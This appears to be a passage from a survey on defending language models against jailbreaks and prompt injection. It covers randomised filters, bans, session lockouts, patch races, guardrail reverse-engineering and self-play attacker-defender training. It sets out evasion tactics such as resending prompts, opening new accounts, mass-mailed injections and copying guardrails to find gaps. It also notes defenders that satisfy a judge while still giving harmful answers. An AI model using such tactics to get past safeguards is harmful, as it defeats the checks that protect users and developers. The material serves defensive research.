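Lucas and colleagues measured the effect in randomised smoothing, the image defence on which SmoothLLM is based, using CIFAR-10 images. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level.

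They also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change to a picture. They made fixed versions of three randomised defences by using the same noise every time. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used around five copies. A second defence gave nearly identical results in both versions. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Under attack, the original classified 88% of pictures correctly, but the version with fixed noise classified 67% correctly. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, and alternating between three matched the original.

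Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning. That may be right, but the 21-point loss is large and contradicts their broader claim that fixing the noise doesn't reduce robustness. A defence that alternates between three patterns also isn't really fixed. An attacker can send the same picture three times to get three different chances, and can predict the next pattern if they know the order.

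Their argument also concerns attackers who know everything about the classifier except its random draws. They accept that randomness can help against attackers who learn only from a system's replies, as most attackers of public language models do. Language models also normally choose their words partly at random, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may get a refusal and then an answer. To remove the Nag Factor, a developer would have to make both the filter and the model's word choices deterministic.

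### Keeping the same draw for each account

A developer could keep some of the benefit of mixing by drawing a filter at random once for each account. An attacker whose only prompt passes filter B would then succeed on 58% of accounts, however often they sent it. An attacker who also has a prompt that passes filter A would need at most two attempts to succeed on any account. With a new draw for every request, that attacker would succeed within two attempts at most 83% of the time.

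Keeping the draw is also worse against an attacker who writes a new prompt for each attempt. The table gives the probability of at least one success, assuming each new prompt succeeds at the rates in the original two-filter table and the attacker splits the attempts optimally between the two attacks.

| Attempts | Filter B always | New draw for every request | One draw per account |
|---|---|---|---|
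| 1 | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 91% | 70% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 83% | 89% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95% | 98% |

From the second attempt on, one draw per account does worse than a new draw for every request, because the attacker learns something about the draw from each failure and can use it to choose the next attack. Mixing beats filter B in every row, but its advantage shrinks from 25 percentage points at one attempt to 5 points at five attempts.

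A developer could instead use a secret key to determine the draw from the prompt's text, so that the same prompt always gets the same filter. Attackers would then gain nothing by resending an identical prompt. However, changing a single comma would produce a new draw, and a program can make thousands of such changes.

### Making each attempt costly

With a new draw for every request, an attempt is as likely to succeed after ten failures as it was at the start, so an attacker for whom the first attempt is worthwhile has no reason to stop after a failure. If a success is worth $100 and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.45, a cost of $10 per attempt won't deter the attacker, who expects to spend only about $22 to succeed. Deterrence would require a cost above $45 per attempt, compared with $70 against filter B alone, so mixing makes it somewhat easier to deter attackers by raising their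 costs.

Bans work differently because they can end the series of attempts. Suppose that each failure leads to a ban with probability b and that a banned attacker can't return. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

S / [S + (1 − S) · b].

If b is 0.1 and S is 0.45, this is 89%. If S is 0.0183, the rate Wang and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5, it is 16%. Without bans, an attacker with that success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 38 independent attempts. Bans are therefore much more useful when the defence already stops nearly every attempt.

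They also require the developer to notice the failures. If random markers work, the model summarises the document and ignores the injected instruction, so the developer sees no sign of an attack. Dorzhiev and Liu recommend combining their markers with a classifier that detects injections, which would also let the developer count the attacks it detects.

### Locking out a session

A service can end a session after a set number of suspicious requests. Pfister and colleagues tested this rule with data from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a secret password. In a trial in October and November 2024, players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions, each consisting of one player's attempts at one level.

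The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks (open conversation, summarising text, or conversation about a single topic). An early level had only a weak instruction to keep the password secret. Three middle levels, in random order, each added one defence: a check for forbidden words, a second run of the model to look for attacks, or a much stricter system prompt. The final level combined all three defences.

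In open conversation, players who beat the weak instruction sent four to seven prompts on average, depending on the model. Those who beat the combined defence sent about 42 with GPT-3.5 and 87 with GPT-4. A developer may therefore be able to identify attackers from their failed attempts, even if it can't recognise the prompt that finally works.

To test the idea, Pfister and colleagues selected successful sessions in which none of the three middle-level defences had blocked the final prompt. They ran all the prompts from these sessions through each defence again and counted how many it flagged. Ending each session at the third flag from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

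The players never faced this lockout, though, and they could be careless because a failed prompt carried no penalty. If they had known that the third flag would end the session, they would probably have chosen their prompts more carefully or practised on another service first. The figure for attackers who know the rule is therefore probably below 75%, although a lockout might persuade some casual attackers to give up.

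### What lockouts cost legitimate users

The combined defence wrongly blocked about 2% of ordinary prompts with the two newer models and 11% with GPT-3.5. Pfister and colleagues also wrote 60 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, such as questions about ciphers and passwords. The defence wrongly blocked 26% to 42% of these.

If p is the probability of a wrong flag on each request, flags are independent, and a session has L requests, a user avoids a lockout at T flags with probability

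Σ C(L, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to T − 1.

The table applies this formula to sessions of 20 harmless requests.

| Wrong flags per request | Locked out at the first flag | Locked out at the third flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 11% | 90% | 38% |
| 26% | 99.8% | 92% |

Waiting for a third flag protects most users when errors are rare, but it hardly helps those whose normal work looks suspicious. Real errors also tend to cluster. A security researcher may ask twenty questions about passwords in a row, and a filter that wrongly flags one will probably wrongly flag others. An average over all users would not show that errors are concentrated on people like this.

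The best threshold depends on λ, the weight that Pfister and colleagues give to usefulness. At λ = 0.4, on the prompts that resembled attacks, the combined defence did best when it ended the session at the second flag. A more accurate filter makes the choice much easier. Anthropic's production filters refuse 0.05% of requests. At that rate, if errors were independent, about one in seven million sessions of 20 requests would contain three wrong refusals.

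### New accounts and other people's accounts

An attacker who can open new accounts can keep trying after a lockout. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02 and every failure produces a flag. If the service locks an account after three flags, one account gives the attacker about a 6% chance of success, and twelve accounts give slightly better than an even chance. How well lockouts work therefore depends on how hard the service can make new accounts to get, or how well it can link accounts that belong to the same person. The Gandalf data can't show how many attackers would open new accounts, because the players didn't need to.

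An attacker can also get around a fixed draw by opening new accounts, since each account gets its own draw. In the earlier example, an attacker whose only prompt passes filter B would succeed on at least one of five accounts 98.7% of the time, the same as with five new draws on one account.

Lockouts fit prompt injection less well because the attacker usually isn't the account holder. Someone could send the same malicious e-mail to 1,000 people whose assistants read their mail. If each copy succeeded with probability 0.0183, about 18 would work, and no account would have received more than one attempt. An attacker could also exploit a strict lockout by sending someone three clumsy injections to get that person's account suspended. For injections, blocking the document or its sender would be better than locking the user's account.

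## The race between finding, repairing and exploiting a weakness

Bans and lockouts limit how often someone can use a working attack. To remove the attack, the developer has to find and repair the weakness behind it, preferably before an attacker finds it. Majumdar and Chavan ask whether a developer who keeps testing and patching will ever finish, and how much of this work is worth paying for. They answer with theorems and simulations and use no data from a real service.

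### When testing and repair can finish

Suppose there is a fixed list of N attacks. In each round the developer tests the system, learns of some attacks that work, and patches them. Majumdar and Chavan assume that testing finds each remaining attack with probability at least ε per round, that a patch for a reported attack works by the next round, and that no later update undoes it.

Any one attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The probability that at least one of the N survives is no greater than the sum of these probabilities, so

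P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

The right-hand side tends to zero, so the developer is certain to finish eventually. Summing that side over all rounds shows that the expected time to finish is at most N/ε.

With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, N/ε is 100,000 rounds. This is far too pessimistic because the bound on the probability exceeds 1 in the early rounds. Capping the bound at 1 shows that the expected time is below 800 rounds, and the developer has at least a 95% chance of finishing within 991. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds to these figures, while halving ε roughly doubles them. A developer should therefore worry most about the attacks that its tests are least likely to find.

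Patching goes faster if one patch covers a whole family of related attacks. Suppose each round of testing tries one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If a patch stops only the attack that testing found, the developer needs about 7,500 rounds on average to patch them all, because most later tests try attacks that are already patched. If the attacks fall into 50 families of 20, and each patch stops a whole family, the average is about 225 rounds. In general, if testing finds a member of family i with probability at least ηᵢ per round, the expected number of rounds is at most Σ 1/ηᵢ. A family that testing rarely reaches can still take a long time to find, however many attacks its patch would stop.

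Patches do not have to be perfect. If a patch clears its family in only half of attempts, and failed patches do no damage, the bound on the expected time doubles. Imperfect patching is closer to what Canesse and colleagues observed.

The assumption that patches last is easier to check. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that the developer keep a growing collection of confirmed attacks and another of harmless prompts, and require every new filter to block all the attacks and allow all the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts rule out a filter that blocks everything. Because a model's replies vary, one retest of each attack isn't enough. A jailbreak that still works 5% of the time will fail, on average, in 19 retests out of 20.

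Nobody can measure ε for an attack that nobody has thought of. The theorem still holds if the chance of finding an attack declines slowly enough over time. If testing finds a particular attack with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, it will eventually find that attack. If the probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that it never will. A developer with a good testing method may therefore never find an attack if it cuts back on testing too quickly.

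### When new attacks keep appearing

The list of attacks also grows, because a model that accepts longer conversations or gains new tools is open to attacks that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions, each attack on an endless list eventually stops working. Even so, there may never be a time when all of them have stopped. For example, if the developer patches the attacks in order, one per round, attack t + 1 still works after t rounds.

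For example, suppose that each month a service gains ten new attacks and the developer finds and repairs a tenth of the open ones. The number of open attacks settles at about 100. Each lasts only ten months on average, but an attacker needs just one that currently works. The theorem is therefore compatible with Apostol Vassilev's proof, which Majumdar and Chavan cite, that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. As the developer's guardrails change, the set of attacks they miss changes too.

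### A race for one weakness

Since some weaknesses will always be open, the developer also has to consider whether attackers will think them worth looking for. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race for a single weakness. As in the earlier Stackelberg games, the defender commits first. It chooses a discovery rate m, at which it finds the weakness before anyone exploits it, and a repair rate μ, at which it ends a compromise that has begun. The attacker responds by choosing its search effort a, and finds the weakness at rate ra, where r is the productivity of the search.

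All the waiting times are random, with the same chance of ending at every moment. The attacker therefore wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), and the compromise then lasts 1/μ on average. If control is worth v per unit of time and each unit of effort costs c, the attacker's expected payoff is

(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca.

Extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains, so there is one best amount. Setting the derivative to zero gives ra + m = √(θm/μ), where θ = vr/c. The probability of compromise is then

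p = 1 − √(mμ/θ),

as long as mμ is less than θ. Once mμ reaches θ, even the first unit of effort costs more than it earns, and the attacker doesn't search at all. The table gives some results for θ = 10.

| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Attacker's search rate ra | Probability of compromise | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.16 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
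| 2 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the probability of compromise from about 0.37 to 0.11, even though repair starts only after a compromise. The higher μ makes a compromise worth less to the attacker, who therefore searches less. If the attacker kept searching at the old rate, the probability would stay at about 0.37. Doubling m instead lowers the probability by the same amount, but each compromise then lasts twice as long as it would with μ doubled.

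Better discovery by the defender can make the attacker work harder. With μ = 2, raising m from 0.5 to 1.25 increases the attacker's search rate from 1.08 to 1.25, because the attacker must search faster to win the race. The probability of compromise still falls, from 0.68 to 0.50. More attempts do not necessarily mean that the defence has failed, as with the patched filter in the two-filter game.

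The model assumes that the attacker's gain grows with time, as it does for someone who sells access to a jailbroken model or steals data through an assistant every day. If the attacker wants only a single answer worth G, repair comes too late to matter, and searching is worthwhile as long as m is below Gr/c, whatever μ is. The repair rate may also be very low for jailbreaks that the developer's monitoring misses.

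### How much protection to buy

Deterring the attacker is not always the cheapest choice. Let L be the defender's loss per unit of time compromised, and κ the price of raising m by 1. Suppose L = 20, μ stays at 2, and m is already 2. With θ still at 10, deterrence requires m = 5.

| Price κ | Discovery rate the defender chooses | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 or more | 2 (buys no more) | 0.37 |
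| 1.25 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
| 1 or less | 5 (deters the attacker) | 0 |

At a price of 1.25, buying enough to deter the attacker would cost 3.75. Stopping at 3.2 costs 1.50 and leaves an expected loss of 2.00, for a total of 3.50. The second option is cheaper, so the defender accepts a 20% risk that it could afford to remove.

In this setting, deterrence is the best choice when κ is at most L/(2θ). If half of the harm fell on other people and the developer ignored that half, L would be 10. At a price of 1, the developer would then buy no extra protection instead of enough to deter the attacker.

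When the developer can also pay for faster repair, in some cases it speeds up both discovery and repair but still does not deter the attacker. The probability of compromise in these cases does not depend on the price of repair. If repair gets cheaper, the developer buys more repair and less discovery, and the product of the two rates stays the same, so compromises become shorter but no less likely. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the probability of compromise is 0.58 whether or not the developer can buy faster repair, but buying it reduces the expected time compromised from 0.58 to 0.25.

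Majumdar and Chavan calculated the best investment for 25,921 combinations of prices, then simulated the race at five of the solutions. At one of these, the formula gives a compromise probability of 0.500, and the simulation gave 0.498. The simulation draws its waiting times from the distributions that the theorems assume, so this agreement confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real attackers. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as "illustrative rather than calibrated". To use the condition mμ ≥ θ, a developer would need to estimate what a weakness is worth to attackers and how fast they find one, neither of which it can observe directly.

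### Control that changes hands unseen

A defender who can't see a compromise has to decide when to act without knowing whether there is anything to repair. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a contest for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by paying for a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and each learns who had control only by moving. A player's payoff is their share of time in control minus their average spending on moves. The game is not zero-sum, because both players pay to move.

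Suppose each move uses resources worth one day of control for the defender and two days for the attacker. If both move at regular intervals from a random starting time, the Nash equilibrium has the defender moving every four days and the attacker every eight. The defender is in control 75% of the time. After subtracting the resources used for moves, the defender's average payoff is worth 0.5 days of control per day, and the attacker's is zero.

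If the attacker also learns, each time it moves, when the defender last moved, it can beat a four-day schedule by always moving just after the defender. The attacker then stays in control almost permanently, while the defender spends resources on moves that achieve almost nothing.

Random timing removes this advantage. The defender can draw the gaps between its moves from an exponential distribution, which makes a move equally likely in the next hour however long ago the last one was. The attacker then can't use the time of the last move to predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best reply is to move at regular intervals, ignoring what it has learned, or to give up. In the example, a defender who still moves every four days on average is in control 52% of the time.

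A defender can also win by moving so often that the attacker can't recover the cost of a move and drops out. This takes at least one move every two days on average, or slightly more if the schedule is regular. The defender then earns 0.5 with either kind of schedule, so random timing matters most to a defender for whom moving that often costs too much. When moves cost both players the same, driving out the attacker costs the defender everything it gains, while the best exponential schedule earns about 0.13. In simulations, a fixed wait followed by a random one earned more than the exponential schedule, with 0.16 at equal costs and 0.72 instead of 0.50 when the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's. Nobody has shown which random schedule is best.

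*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, recommends resetting passwords at random intervals instead of every 90 days. For language models, the closest match is an agent that runs for weeks and stores notes for itself. A prompt injection could corrupt those notes without anyone noticing, so the developer could reset the agent at random times.

Jailbreaks fit the FlipIt model less well. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a later extension, restates the original rule that one player controls the whole resource at any time, whereas a jailbreak user shares the service with everyone else. A jailbreak user can also tell when a patch has arrived, because the jailbreak stops working, so randomising the timing of patches conceals little. If the developer updates its filter every seven days, a jailbreak first used just after an update lasts a week. If the gaps between updates are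 random and exponentially distributed with an average of seven days, the jailbreak lasts a week on average, whenever the user starts.

### Turning a patch back into an attack

Attackers can learn from a published patch. Majumdar and Chavan's race and FlipIt leave this out, so in both a repair only helps the defender. Bao and colleagues' game between two countries includes it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also includes it, in a game about software vulnerabilities. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it gradually. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit (code that makes use of it) or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step per week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it uses.

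For Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model considered, these probabilities imply that a defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, while an attacker needs about seven to build an exploit independently. An attacker who starts from the patch needs a little over three weeks. By then, only about 38% of users have installed the patch, because full adoption takes nine weeks.

How much the attacker relies on patches depends mainly on how quickly users install them. The patch route's share falls to zero once adoption takes about two weeks or less. It peaks at 21% when there is one flaw and at 54% when there are two, where a patch for one can come out while the attacker is still working on the other.

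Landolt and colleagues got their success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to estimate them from benchmark results while playing five kinds of security expert. The estimate for working backwards from a patch now looks much too low. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for all six versions they tried, each in less than two days and for about $1,000 in computing costs. However, preparing the experiments cost over $100,000, similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, and the exploits for the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw.

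Attackers already watch for patches. KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026) reports that the maintainer of a web library published a fix and found probes for that flaw in his server's logs about ten minutes later. His own AI agent had built an exploit in under a minute from a rough hint about where to look. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes from the same case that a rumour of a flaw can be enough to build an exploit. If so, keeping a patch's code secret protects users only as long as the description of the flaw also stays secret.

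### Filters with hidden code and visible answers

Much of this danger disappears when a company runs the filter on its own computers, because it can update the filter for every user at once. In Landolt and colleagues' game, this would count as immediate adoption, and attackers would gain nothing from the patch route. The danger remains for models and filters that people download, because old copies keep working and anyone can compare the old and new versions.

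A patch can help attackers find related weaknesses that it missed. With ordinary software, attackers can read the repaired code, and in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI attackers who could read it won 115 of 117 rounds. A patch to a hosted filter can also help them, but they have to infer what changed from the filter's answers.

Outsiders can often tell that a hosted model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. The checks use the probabilities that some services report for each word. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the words the model produces. Both methods detect changes to the model but not their purpose. A new filter separate from the model would not affect these tests unless it blocked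 one of the test prompts.

Working out what a patch changed is harder for a filter than for ordinary software. Old versions of ordinary software usually remain available, but the developer has withdrawn the old filter, so an attacker needs a record of its answers. If a patch changes the answer to one in 1,000 of the prompts on record, the attacker has to resend about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. Some of those prompts may get the attacker banned.

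Attackers could also try to copy the filter. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report copying the guardrails of three commercial chatbots from their visible answers for less than $85, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92. Such a copy might show roughly what a filter blocks, but it is probably too crude to reveal a patch. If copies made before and after a patch each disagree with the filter they imitate on up to 8% of prompts, their errors would hide a change that affects 0.1%.

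An attacker can copy a model more exactly when each answer contains more information. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model reconstructed hidden medical models from their answers in a median of 16 minutes, with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. Those models were small and returned a precise number for every query. A filter that only blocks or allows gives at most one bit per query, so developers should avoid showing users the filter's confidence scores.

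An attacker can get past a filter without making a full copy of it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) proves that, for a simple family of classifiers, finding an input that evades detection can take far fewer queries than mapping the whole boundary between what they block and what they allow. Language filters are more complicated, but the same is probably true of them, because an attacker needs only one gap.

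In Majumdar and Chavan's game, any information that a patch gives away would raise r, the productivity of the attacker's search, and so raise θ. Suppose that m = 2 and the developer doubles its repair rate from 2 to 4, but the extra patches make the attacker's search 50% more productive. θ rises from 10 to 15, and the probability of compromise falls from 0.37 to 0.27. It would fall to 0.11 if the patches didn't help the attacker. If the patches doubled the attacker's productivity, the probability would stay at 0.37, although each compromise would still be half as long.

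## Training attacker and defender models against each other

A developer can find some weaknesses before attackers do by training its own attacker and defender. In self-play safety training, one language model writes attacks, another answers them, and a judge, usually a third model, scores each exchange. Reinforcement learning then makes both players more likely to repeat whatever earned them a high score. When an attack works, the next updates train the defender to resist it, and the attacker has to find another. The developer can repeat this cycle thousands of times before release.

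### A round of training

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a single model as both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request, disguising the harmful ones and making the harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

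In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train separate attacker and defender models, arguing that the opposing goals would pull a shared model in conflicting directions. They update one model while holding the other fixed, then swap. The table gives the defender's score for each outcome. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, plus a term for keeping to the required format.

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
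|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless request | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

OpenAI has used the method at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, with about as much compute as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, dipped when the defender learned to resist it, and recovered when the attacker found the next one. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the two sides did not just cycle as the players in the two-filter game do.

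OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. In a test on scenarios outside the training data, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new model. In tests with other held-out attacks and task types, GPT-5.6 resisted about 50% to 89% of attacks.

### What the equilibrium theorems prove

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender's expected score is at least zero for every prompt. They assume that a refusal never scores below zero and that a harmful answer scores −1. If the defender's expected score on some prompt were negative, the attacker could always send that prompt, so the defender's expected score at equilibrium would be negative too. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

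A defender can have an expected score of zero and still give many harmful answers. Suppose there are only two prompts. On the first, the best available reply is a refusal, which scores 0. On the second, an excellent answer scores 1 and a harmful one −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender refuses it. If the second prompt arrived, the defender would give the excellent answer half the time and the harmful one otherwise. This is a Nash equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt, which also yields 0 on average, and the defender loses nothing by handling that prompt badly, since it never comes.

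Wen and colleagues rule this out by treating the game as sequential. The attacker moves first, and the defender sees the prompt before answering. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must play a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A best response has the highest possible average score, so every answer the defender has any chance of giving must achieve the highest possible score. A refusal scores at least zero, so these answers must too, and none of them can be an answer that the judge scores as harmful.

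This guarantee is stronger, but the proof uses only the defender's half of the definition. It shows that a defender who gives a top-scoring answer to every prompt never gives a harmful one, which would be true even without an attacker. The attacker matters in practice because nobody can train a model on every prompt, and a good attacker finds the prompts where the model still fails.

With the scores in the table above, the two guarantees are the same if the attacker can send any prompt. The defender's best score is 1.5 for every request, so the value of the game is 1.5. If the defender did worse on any prompt, the attacker would have a reason to send that prompt.

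### Results on harmful requests

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. For the largest, the success rate of disguised harmful requests from one benchmark fell from 74% to 37%. Training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks lowered it only to 51%. The model stayed about as useful only because Liu and colleagues also trained it on ordinary conversations. Without those conversations, the share of its answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's fell from 37% to 21%.

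Wen and colleagues trained three models from the same families and compared the results with those of Liu and colleagues. The table shows their measurements on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| | Original model | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of disguised requests, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Success of disguised requests, WildGuardTest | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
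| Success of TAP, an automated search | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Success of AutoDAN-turbo, another search | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Requests for which at least one of ten multi-turn attacks worked | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| Harmless but alarming-sounding requests answered | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| Answers preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo | 33.7% | 34.3% | 33.2% |

Both methods helped against every kind of attack, but much less against attackers who adapt to the model's replies than against fixed lists of prompts. Wen and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, but it lowered TAP's success rate only to 61%. This model lost little of its usefulness, but in the 14-billion-parameter version, the share of answers preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 38% to 31%.

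It is less clear how much of the benefit came from training the attacker. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker and trained only the defender, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, lower than with the full method. But the defender answered only 81% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, and the share of its answers preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 23%. So in this experiment, training the attacker as well mainly made the defender more useful.

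### Agents that use tools

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to prompt injection. The defender is an agent that carries out a task, such as a purchase, through a series of tool calls. The attacker controls only certain passages in the text that the tools return. If one injection fails, the attacker can read what the defender did and write a better one for the next passage.

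The attacker scores 1 if it achieves its goal, and 0.05 if it fails but all its injections were properly formatted. The defender scores 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing at the task without being compromised, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The game is not zero-sum, because when an attack fails, the defender's score depends on whether the user's task gets done and the attacker's does not. The theorems above don't apply, because they require the defender to have an option that guarantees at least zero, and here even stopping work scores −0.2.

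These scores also encourage some risk-taking. If a defender that carries on has a probability p of being compromised and otherwise completes the task, carrying on scores 1 − 2p on average. This is better than the −0.2 for stopping as long as p is below 60%. A developer who thought a compromise much worse than an unfinished task would need a larger penalty for being compromised.

Training had three stages. First, the attacker learned from successful attacks by stronger models. Then the attacker and defender, both based on the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, trained against current and earlier versions of each other. Finally, two much stronger models carried out tasks while the trained attackers tried to mislead them, and the defender learned to imitate the runs in which the stronger models completed the task safely. The table gives averages over three evaluations of 1,187 attacked tasks each.

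| Defender | Attack success rate | Attacked tasks completed safely | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Trained alone on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Self-play, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Self-play, with earlier opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| The same, after imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement came in the last stage, but a further comparison suggests that self-play contributed to it by providing harder examples and a better starting point. When the original model imitated runs that the stronger models had completed under fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 15.0%. Using runs completed under the self-play attackers lowered it to 6.0%, and starting from the self-play defender as well lowered it to about 0.3%. The method requires a stronger model to imitate, which the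 developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

### Attackers that settle on a few tricks

The guarantees assume that the attacker can express every attack, or that the defender has learned the best reply to prompts it has never seen. Reinforcement learning tends to work against these assumptions. It makes the attack that currently scores best more likely, and does nothing to preserve a second method that works slightly less well. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic, even though it started from many different requests. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

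*DACE* (2026) defines this collapse with entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads its attempts. If p(i) is the share of attacks in category i, and there are n categories, the attacker has collapsed when

−Σᵢ p(i) · log p(i) / log n

falls below a chosen threshold. The ratio is 1 if the attacker uses all categories equally and 0 if it uses only one. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics and report an effective number of 1.9 for the attacker that trained alone and 4.6 with self-play. If they calculated this number from the entropy in the usual way, the ratios are about 0.18 and 0.43, so even the self-play attacker covered the list very unevenly.

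If the attacker is narrow, the defender never trains against the attacks it doesn't try, and may forget how to resist those it has stopped using. *DACE* describes both problems in games like that of Wen and colleagues, and adds a reward for variety and a pool of old attacks that the defender keeps training on. Zhang and colleagues achieve something similar by keeping earlier versions of both players as opponents, an approach related to fictitious play. They report that this lowered the attack success rate by a little over two percentage points compared with self-play against only the latest opponents.

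Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies when they faced a single defender. Training against many defenders with different strengths rewarded the attacker for probing each one's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues instead started the attacker with examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. An attacker that started without these examples relied increasingly on a few methods during training.

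None of these remedies is known to be enough. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich, 2026) reports that its training algorithm, which Wen and colleagues also use, tends to reduce the variety of attacks. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sets out experiments to separate the possible causes, which include the defender's adaptation, the reward, the size of each update and differences in how well attacks work at the start. The loss of variety can also be hard to notice. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), which studies models that set each other reasoning problems, standard measures of variety in wording failed to detect it.

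### How close training comes to equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. One test is to look for an attacker that does better than the trained one, since none should exist at equilibrium. Wen and colleagues ran 600 harmful requests through their trained attacker and through the model it had started from. The trained attacker succeeded 58% of the time against the original Qwen model, compared with 37% for the untrained one. It succeeded only 9.0% of the time against the defender it had trained with, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker. The difference between 9.0% and 10.5% could be due to chance, but the trained attacker had clearly lost its advantage. The automated searches, which the defender had not trained against, did far better on another set of requests. If training had reached the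 equilibrium, every attack on the trained defender would have a success rate of zero.

Zhang and colleagues checked this more directly by freezing their final defender and continuing to train an attacker against it. The attacker never succeeded in more than 0.6% of the runs in which it got to make an attempt. That rate is low, but the attacker was built on the same model as the defender and had already trained for a long time in the same game. When GPT-5.4 wrote the injections for another benchmark, with one chance to revise each, it succeeded 14.1% of the time. The self-play defender had let through 15.8% before the imitation stage, so that stage nearly eliminated the familiar attacks but made little difference to GPT-5.4's.

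### Whether the judge is right

The theorems define safety by the judge's score, so a defender could fully meet that definition and still give harmful answers that the judge misses. Training may even favour such answers, because the defender receives the same reward for them as for safe ones.

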